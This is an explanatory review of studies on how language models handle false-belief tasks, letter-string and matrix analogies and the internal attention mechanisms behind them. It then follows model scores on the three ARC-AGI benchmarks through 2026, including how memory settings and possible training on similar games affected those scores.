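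- Photograph: someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue, and then Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- Code: a Python program copies a list, then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

In each problem, something records a situation, and then the situation changes. Each problem also has a matching version in which the record is accurate at the end, because Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the change, or the program gives the same list a second name instead of copying it.

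The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 1,920 attention heads. Each head is one set of the queries, keys and values described earlier. They ran the model on one problem, saved the output of a single head, and inserted it while the model worked on the twin problem. If the answer shifted, that head carried relevant information.

They found two mostly separate groups of heads. One, about two thirds of the way through the network, registers whether the record is out of date, and a later one retrieves the answer. The heads that mattered for beliefs were largely the same ones that mattered for photographs (correlation 0.76) and code (0.87). The signals were also partly interchangeable. Adding the "out of date" signal from photographs to stories about Alice moved the model's answers by 23.2 units, slightly more than the signal from belief stories did (20.9), and the signal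 from code moved them by 15.6. Transfer to code was weaker, at less than 40% of the effect of code's own signal.

People may do this differently. In brain scans, the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, although some researchers dispute that it is specialised for thinking about minds. Sahin and colleagues found no equivalent specialisation in the model, but they can't rule out that it exists in parts they did not identify. They used only three simple story templates with one change in each, and neither of the two models they studied was a leading one in 2026.

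### A model of minds or a pattern in text

De Haan and colleagues cite two conditions that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set for a valid test of theory of mind. The character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's, and it must be impossible to explain success by a simpler process. The Sally-Anne task meets the first condition, but the findings about photographs and code suggest that it fails the second, at least for Qwen, because a process unrelated to minds can produce the answer.

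But the second condition may be too strict. A system that tracks what Alice has seen, detects that it no longer matches the world, and predicts her actions from it has done what the task is supposed to measure. The system is more general if the same machinery also handles Python variables. De Haan and colleagues avoid the issue by crediting a system with a skill if it reliably acts as if it has that skill. In their view, asking whether the understanding is "real" is useful only if the answer affects what the system does.

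Much of this could be learned from text, since writers constantly mention what people think, want and know. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* proposes a way to measure how much. If a model's word predictions account for people's answers to a false-belief story, exposure to language could in principle explain the human ability. If what the character knows still affects people's answers after controlling for those predictions, something else must contribute. When Sean Trott and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, its predictions explained only part of the effect on people's answers.

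*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tested two small models trained on roughly as much language as a child hears. Training on more text improved their results on several causal and physical tasks, but their answers about beliefs remained fragile and depended on the format of the question. Most of these tasks are trivial for leading models, which were trained on far more text. A child who passes the Sally-Anne task at four has heard less language than those models were trained on, but has a great deal of experience with people.

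How well tests can settle the dispute depends on how precisely each side states its view. The claim that "the model answers with the old location whenever a character leaves" is precise, and the story in which Lin phones Adu refutes it. But a sceptic can explain each success with a more complicated pattern, and a believer can dismiss each failure as a mistake people make too. Researchers have had a similar argument about analogies with altered alphabets. Both sides would have to say before testing which changes to a story should affect the answer. If a model tracks what characters can see, replacing cardboard with glass should change its answer, and replacing Sally with Fatima should not.

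Even complete success on false-belief stories would cover only part of intuitive psychology. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) points out that these stories test reasoning about what people think, not understanding of what they feel. For reasoning about beliefs, the studies of networks' internal workings suggest a more direct experiment, checking whether the heads that handle Alice and the food truck also control a model's answers to Sclar's much more varied stories. Sahin and colleagues say they have not yet tested this.

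## Analogies in language models trained to predict text

Language models are a good test of how much a system can learn about relations without labels or a special module for them. Most of a model's training is next-word prediction. The network receives the start of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that does. If the text begins "the cup fell off the" and continues with "table", a network that gave "table" a probability of 0.25 gets a penalty of −log₂(0.25) = 2, and one that gave it 0.5 gets a penalty of 1. Researchers have used analogies to test whether this training teaches models to reason about relations.

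### Letter strings

An analogy carries a relation from one set of things to another. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a miniature version that uses only letters:

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?

Only the last letter has changed, from d to the next letter in the alphabet, e. The last letter of the new string is l, so the same change gives i j k m. Someone could also answer i j k e, using the rule "replace the last letter with e". That rule fits the example too, but it is less abstract, and researchers count i j k m as correct.

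The same puzzle works in a made-up alphabet, which the test-taker can see. Several studies have used one in which the first nine letters are x y l k w b f z t and the 13th to 18th are q a h v g m.

If q a h v becomes q a h g, what does k w b f become? In this alphabet g comes right after v and z right after f, so the answer is k w b z. In a harder version the last letter moves two places, so q a h v becomes q a h m and k w b f becomes k w b t. The rules are no more complicated than before, but knowing the ordinary alphabet doesn't help.

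### GPT-3 and the college students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Language models of the time could not process pictures, so the researchers turned Raven's matrices into grids of digits:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | ? |

Here the digits go up by one along each row, so the answer is 6. Other grids combined up to three rules. The researchers invented this kind of puzzle for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers.

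GPT-3 beat the average of 40 students on every type of matrix problem, though the best student got everything right. It also beat the average of 57 students on letter strings, and did well on a variant that asks what "cold cool warm" becomes if a b c becomes a b d (the answer is "cold cool hot"). The students were clearly better than GPT-3 at matching stories with the same pattern of cause and effect. In one story, a mule wants some pears to find out whether they are rotten, as he suspects, but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl wants some records to find out whether they are as bad as they look, but can't afford them. In the wrong answer, the girl can't afford the records and then decides that they are probably boring.

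Webb and his colleagues also gave GPT-3 a problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 missed this when it got the problem alone, but found it after reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. It failed without the story even though its training text probably included both the problem and the story, since they are well known in psychology.

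These results show that a language model could solve new kinds of analogy without training on them, but not how it did so. Sequences like a b c d and 2 3 4 are extremely common in text, so a method that works only on familiar sequences could produce the same scores.

### Altered alphabets and moved blanks

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested that possibility with shuffled alphabets. They found that GPT-3 did much worse on most of the altered problems, while people's scores stayed high. The exception was the task of removing a repeated letter, which doesn't require knowing the order of the alphabet.

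Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison. They moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. In the digit matrices, they replaced the digits with symbols or left a random cell blank instead of the last one.

| Accuracy | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, all alphabets together | 75.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
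| Digit matrices | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Matrices with symbols | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Digit matrices with the blank moved | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

On simple letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models' scores dropped sharply, most of all with symbols. When the new string also differed in some other way, for instance by running backwards, people averaged only 35.8% and GPT-4 averaged 27.1%.

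On the matrix problems, replacing digits with symbols made hardly any difference to the models' accuracy, so they did not depend on familiar digits. But moving the blank cut their accuracy by about 33 percentage points, although the rules were the same and GPT-4 could correctly say where the blank was. Lewis and Mitchell had told the models to give only the answer, so the models could not work through the grid in writing first. The models' success therefore depended on how a problem was presented, at least when they had to answer immediately.

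### Counting letters or finding the rule

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who ran the GPT-3 study, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025) that their critics' alphabets also tested counting. They pointed out that to get from v to m in the shuffled alphabet, a model has to work out that v is the 16th letter and m the 18th. When asked how far apart two letters were, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

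They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Its accuracy was about the same as people's, compared with 21.7% for ordinary GPT-4. When they told the new version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from the code. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 draft of the same paper gives an example. GPT-4 wrote a short program to look up the position of each letter, noticed that the last one had moved two places, and applied the same change to k w b f. In positions, the problem looks like this:

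13 14 15 16 becomes 13 14 15 18, so 4 5 6 7 becomes 4 5 6 9, and the ninth letter is t.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code or that positions mattered. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, which rules out memorised answers. In nine out of ten cases of one type of problem, it didn't use code to measure the gap between letters, and it got all nine wrong.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the positions, so failure on a shuffled alphabet doesn't prove that a model can't reason by analogy. But the code also turned an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one about numbers, which removes some of what the critics wanted to test. Webb and his colleagues accept this, and argue that people also solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones.

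Counting can't explain everything, though. Finding a missing digit in the middle of a matrix doesn't involve an alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell had also checked that their models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabets, and most of their simple letter strings needed steps of no more than one letter.

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues found the same mismatch in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026). They gave five puzzles in each of three alphabets to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and four models. The children averaged 62% with the Latin alphabet, 66% with the Greek and 67% with a list of symbols. GPT-4o scored 85%, 63% and 48%. Claude 3.5 named neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets, but its score on the analogies fell from 68% with Latin letters to 46% with symbols.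 These models date from 2024, and the researchers limited each model's answers to ten tokens.

### Newer models on altered tasks

Models that reason in writing before they answer do much better. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each in the same shuffled alphabet:

| Model | Steps of one place | Steps of two places |
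|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People averaged 51.5% on the two-place problems in the earlier study by Webb, Holyoak and Lu. Four of the five models beat that, so the finding that only people cope with a shuffled alphabet is out of date. OpenAI also had a stronger model than GPT-5.4 by then. But GLM-5.3 did worse than people, and some models that did well overall did badly on some kinds of problem. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, corrected the wrong letter in only 3% of sequences when the steps were two places.

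The test used a single alphabet that has been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on it. Long and colleagues also don't report whether the models could run code. The scores therefore don't show whether newer models have learned to count positions themselves.

Some strong models still fail on other altered tasks. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that need an inventive answer and on riddles with no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on the first kind but only 30.1% on the second, where in 78% of cases it kept reasoning as if there were a trick. Claude made a similar mistake when it took a story about a flower in plain sight for a classic false-belief task. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 97.8% to 91.1%, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had fallen to 48.3%. So not all language models share this weakness, and a newer version of a model can largely lose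 it.

A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares OpenAI's o3 with people on grid puzzles. o3 matched people's accuracy when it received the grids as text, but for about 27% of its correct answers, it stated a rule that was wrong or not the intended one, compared with about 7% for people.

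### Induction heads

Scores reveal little about how a model reaches its answers, so other researchers have traced the process inside the network. One of the simplest mechanisms they found continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text begins "Mrs Okafor opened the letter" and later comes to "Mrs" again. A transformer can predict "Okafor" with two attention heads in different layers:

1. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The representation of "Okafor" now includes the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
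2. At the second "Mrs", the head in the later layer searches for a token that followed an earlier "Mrs". It finds "Okafor" and raises the probability of that word.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the later head an induction head. It works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so it uses the relation "came right after" rather than a list of memorised phrases. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that ordinary attention heads learn this procedure during normal training, without anyone designing them to do it.

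Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form quite suddenly, early in training, at the same time as models become much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. When the researchers switched off these heads in small models, much of that ability disappeared. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt without any change to the parameters. The researchers suggested that induction heads might also be behind most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence for this was mainly a correlation.

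Later work revised this view. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, using tasks with ten worked examples each. The output of function-vector heads represents the task itself, and adding this output when a prompt has no examples can make a model do the task anyway. Switching off function-vector heads made the models much worse at the tasks. In models with over a billion parameters, switching off induction heads did no more harm than switching off random heads, as long as the researchers left on the heads that did both jobs. Some function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards a more abstract mechanism.

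### From words to roles and back

An ordinary induction head can't complete this pattern:

cat dog cat, sun pen sun, hat cup ?

The word "cup" hasn't appeared before, so there is nothing to copy from after it. The answer is "hat", because each group has the form ABA. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Meta's Llama3-70B solves such problems. It was right 95% of the time on groups of random words that followed either ABA or ABB. They found three sets of attention heads that do the work in order:

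1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn words into roles. At the second "cat", they find that it matches the first word of its group, so they mark it as an A. They do the same for the second "sun".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of roles. Both complete groups end in A, so the next word should be an A.
3. Retrieval heads, in the late layers, turn the role back into a word. In the last group the A is "hat", so the model answers "hat".

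The early heads mainly pass on the matching word's position, with much less information about which word it was. This makes them a rough version of the relational bottleneck, but Llama3-70B learned this restriction from text instead of having it built in.

To show that the heads cause the answer, the researchers had to separate a word's role from the word itself. They used pairs of prompts like these, which are shortened to one complete group each:

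- ABA: cat dog cat, hat cup ?
- ABB: dog cat cat, cup hat ?

The third word is "cat" in both prompts, but it is an A in one and a B in the other. The right answer to both is "hat". The researchers took a head's output from the ABB prompt and inserted it while the model processed the ABA prompt, the method that Sahin and colleagues later used on belief stories. If the head carried only the word, the answer would still be "hat". If it carried the role B, the answer should change to "cup", the B of the ABA prompt. A small number of heads, in the expected layers and positions, pushed the answer towards "cup".

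When the researchers also switched off the most important heads of any of the three types, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off unimportant heads from the same layers had the same effect only once almost all the heads in the model were off.

The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from the ordinary induction heads (correlation 0.13) but nearly the same as the function-vector heads (0.82), which fits Yin and Steinhardt's results. This is strong evidence that Llama3-70B uses roles for this task. The roles aren't fully abstract, though, because the heads' output still contains some information about the words. The task is also much simpler than most analogies and requires only one relation, sameness. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 used the same steps on letter strings, where the order of the alphabet matters.

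### Why networks learn roles

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns of meaningless tokens. They measured how often swapping the signal for A with the signal for B made a network give the other rule's answer. A high rate means the network relies on roles.

The rate depended mostly on the variety of the training data. It was 0% with 50 different tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more, though some networks with few tokens did develop roles after much longer training. In another experiment, some tokens appeared only as A or only as B, so a network could often get the answer from the token alone. The networks used roles less when there were more of these tokens, and the rate was near zero when all the tokens were of this kind. Most of these networks still answered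 correctly on data like their training data, so accuracy alone would not have shown whether they used roles.

A plain network without attention, which received all the tokens at once, also reached 100%, though it took about twice as many training steps as a transformer. This is evidence that a network doesn't need a built-in way to compare things in pairs, at least for sequences of five tokens and with millions of examples. The success of transformers could not show this, because attention is a built-in way to make such comparisons. However, Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama3-70B and applied the rule differently.

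### Relations that people wrote down

Researchers still disagree about how much of this a model finds by itself, because people had already recorded many of the relations in its training text, from the order of the alphabet to sentences containing "because". Some argue that the word "unsupervised" therefore overstates what the model learned by itself. GPT-3's results are also harder to interpret because the version that Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested had been trained on human feedback as well, though some earlier versions did well on part of the tests without that training.

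The matrices are a clear example of how text helps a model. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes how the researchers converted each visual element into attributes such as type, size and colour, and gave the model only the result. Webb, Holyoak and Lu acknowledge that their digits came "already parsed", whereas someone looking at a Raven's puzzle has to pick out the shapes first. The grid-puzzle study suggests that this help can be large, because o3 produced the correct grid only 29.2% of the time when it received the grids as pictures instead of text.

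Li and Webb's experiment is the best evidence against the objection. Their tokens had no meanings, and no sentence in the training data described a rule, so the networks could not have copied the idea of a role from anything people had written. But the researchers had generated every sequence from a rule, and the networks learned roles reliably only when there was no easier way to predict the next token. Ordinary text may similarly push models to learn relations, because its vocabulary is huge and the same word appears in many roles.

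Both sides can accept that Llama3-70B worked out that "hat" was an A without being given that label. They disagree about how impressive this is, given that its input already came as separate words. Slot Attention and V-JEPA started from pixels and learned far less about objects and their interactions.

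## Learning unfamiliar games: the three ARC-AGI benchmarks

Letter strings and stories test relations that people have often written about. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to remove most of the help that such writing gives. They contain no words, and each has its own rule. ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026) consists of games without instructions. The best score on the games rose from below 1% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September.

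### How an ARC puzzle works

A puzzle typically shows three pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver has to work out the rule that turns each "before" into its "after" and apply it to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and the solver gets two attempts (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

Here is a very small example with one row per grid. The numbers stand for colours, and 0 is empty.

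| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 0 5 0 0 0 | 3 3 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 6 6 6 0 0 | 0 0 6 6 6 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 7 7 0 2 2 2 2 | 0 0 0 2 2 2 2 |
| Test | 8 8 8 0 1 1 0 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the block on the left, keep colour 3, erase single cells or keep the longest block. In the second example, the block that stays is on the right and has colour 6, so the first two rules are wrong. In the third example, a block of two disappears, so the rule can't be to erase single cells. The remaining rule is to keep the longest block, so the answer is 8 8 8 0 0 0 0. Being the longest is a relation between blocks, so the rule also works for colours that weren't in the examples.

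The puzzles assume basic knowledge of objects, agents, number and space, which children usually have before the age of four. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Early language models could hardly solve any of these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The winner of a 2020 competition had already solved about 20% with a much cruder method, trying out combinations of handwritten operations, according to ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

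In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% when it sampled six solutions per puzzle and 87.5% when it sampled 1,024. The first setting cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5.

Chollet's explanation was that an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs learned from text, and a prompt makes it retrieve one and run it. That fails when the puzzle needs a program the model doesn't have. He thought o3 could put together a new one by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, though he acknowledged that this was a guess.

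OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training, so it was unclear how much of the improvement came from familiarity with the format. o3's explanations of its answers to similar puzzles also showed that a correct grid doesn't prove that a model found the right rule.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the new methods

ARC-AGI-2 puzzles often combine several rules. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. In 2025, o3 scored 3%, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 later reached 52.9% at $1.90 per puzzle. It also cites an average of 60% for people, but notes that it isn't clear which puzzles this covers. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5%, according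 to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Several methods contributed to this progress:

- Longer reasoning: the model tries out ideas in writing, checks them and starts again. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.
- Program writing: a model writes many candidate programs, runs them on the example pairs and revises the ones that come closest. In the small puzzle above, a program that erases single cells would fail on the third example.
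- Test-time training: the system adjusts its parameters using the examples in the puzzle it is solving. The team that won the 2025 competition did this and scored 24%.
- Reinforcement learning on reasoning: during training, developers reward chains of reasoning that end in the right answer. This suits tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as ARC puzzles.

CompressARC, a small network with 76,000 parameters, starts each puzzle with random parameter values and learns only from that puzzle. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, far more than GPT-4o. Some ARC rules can therefore be learned without human text or other puzzles, although CompressARC's designers built assumptions about symmetry into the network.

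The leading models may have had the opposite advantage, that of having trained on similar puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the code. Chollet and colleagues inferred that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer could even have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning. Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether any such preparation was deliberate or how much it had raised scores, but they designed the next test to be harder to prepare for.

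### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* introduced the benchmark's 135 games on 25 March 2026. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 hidden, with 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The hidden games address ARC Prize's complaint that developers could see every game in the old Atari tests in advance. ARC Prize also complained that those tests did not account for how much practice an agent needed.

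On each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes the last move. Nothing changes until the player acts. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and how to reply, but it has to find out for itself what the keys do, which shape it controls and what counts as winning. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go".

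In one game, cd82, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the corner. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player learned earlier. ARC Prize checked that random play could not complete any level after the first, even in runs of a million steps.

### Scoring by number of actions

*ARC-AGI-3* scores each completed level by comparing the model's number of actions with a person's:

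level score = (person's actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes. Later levels have more weight, so level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. Suppose a model completes the first three levels of a six-level game:

| Level | Person's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
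| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | – | not completed | 0% | 15 |

The model gets 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 points out of 21, or 21%. ARC Prize stops a model that uses more than five times the human number of actions on a level, so a model can't practise for hundreds of hours as the DQN did on Frostbite.

The human number originally came from the second-best player on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median of players who completed the level, partly because a single lucky run could set the standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this and another small change raised scores by about half a percentage point.

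When ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, it means only that at least two people completed each game. In its records for the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, and only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester scored 48%. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than a typical person.

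### Scores from March to November 2026

| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard test | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved between moves | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2, reasoning preserved between moves | 100% |

After Astra's release, Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Google and Anthropic soon caught up, and by mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72%.

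Several smaller models were still below 6% on ARC-AGI-3, even though they did well on the earlier puzzles. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Being good at the puzzles evidently doesn't make a model good at the games, where the player has to produce the evidence by acting instead of being given examples chosen to reveal the rule.

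Programs built for the benchmark can get much better results from limited computing power. Competition entries must run offline on one graphics chip within nine hours (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). In June 2026 the leading entry, by Tufa Labs, used an open model with 27 billion parameters that played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize, Tufa found that the model played worse when given ready-made tools. By December, Tufa had won the competition with a score of 72.56% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

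### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays along with the models' explanations of their moves, and found three common problems.

The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. By its sixth move in the bucket game, Opus had identified that one key turned the bucket and another applied the paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the bucket first and then dip it to match the pattern.

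The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about combining keys, as if it were Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Prior knowledge hindered the models, as it did the people who headed for the princess and missed the hidden rewards.

Finally, a model could win a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them.

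The two models failed differently on ar25, a game about reflections. Opus recognised the mirrored movement almost immediately and completed the first level, but then made up rules about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror effect, but it kept returning to ideas from Tetris, Frogger and Pong and never acted on the right one. ARC Prize summarises the difference by saying that Opus settled on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to settle on any.

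GPT-5.6 was the first leading model to complete a whole game in ARC Prize's tests. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model almost always worked out the basic mechanics. It lost when it had to combine them into a long plan.

### What a model remembers between moves

Some of these failures were due to the test. On 29 July OpenAI pointed out that the official set-up deleted GPT-5.6's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. The same problem may explain why GPT-5.5 kept going back to theories it had already considered.

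OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI calls this summarising compaction. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers such changes fair if they are settings that any customer can use for any task, but not if they are software made for the benchmark. An earlier experiment shows why. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a program that researchers at Duke University had written after studying three of the games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the program. Much of the 97.1% therefore reflected what the researchers knew about the games.

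ARC Prize now uses two set-ups. In the Standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and compaction shortens long records. ARC Prize tested Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
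| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 37-point difference between Astra's best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, is therefore mostly due to what it could remember (the difference is 36 points at maximum effort in both set-ups). When Astra kept its earlier work, thinking harder about each move made little difference to its score, which suggests that much of its effort in the Standard set-up went into repeating earlier reasoning. Astra should have little hidden reasoning to keep at the "none" setting, so the better record of past moves probably helped too.

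ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in the Standard set-up, which is also the same for every company's models. But the Provider Adapter allows a fairer comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking on the previous move.

### Astra's notes

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured pieces by clicking on controls. One of Astra's plans read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". This means lengthening the colour-8 piece to 3, pulling the colour-10 piece back to 2, and then shortening the colour-8 piece to 1. Another note listed the coordinates of the control for each operation. In a different game, a note recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing.

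These notes record objects, relations between them and the effects of actions, so they form a small causal model of the kind that Lake and colleagues thought the DQN needed. Astra received each grid as text and had to work out which cells belonged together, whereas Kansky and colleagues gave their Schema Network a list of objects. A model in the Standard set-up relies on its notes from one move to the next, so these notes probably guided Astra's play.

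Claude Opus 5 had shown something similar in July, when it wrote equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise. In another set-up, where Astra could also run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding a route, then added one for combat and one for predicting the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened.

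Using the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the median player on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The median covers only players who completed the level. Once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even on games they could solve.

Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated by the notes. But he said the key question was how robust this ability is, and pointed out that outsiders know little about how Astra works.

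### Preparation for the test

Astra worked out the rules and goals of hidden games without labels or instructions, but the games may have been less new to it than they seem. ARC-AGI-3's format was public for months before the big gains of July and September, so developers could have trained models on similar games without seeing the hidden ones. ARC Prize's leaderboard is meant to discount such preparation, but outsiders can't inspect the training data.

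The best evidence on this comes from Guanghan Ning's tests of Claude Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less there than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. It did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with training on games of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one odd game could be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly, though by much less.

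Astra's other results were mixed too. It ranked first among 268 models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. But on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6, according to Pixel Magazine. So the eightfold rise on ARC-AGI-3 did not come with an equally large improvement on every other benchmark.

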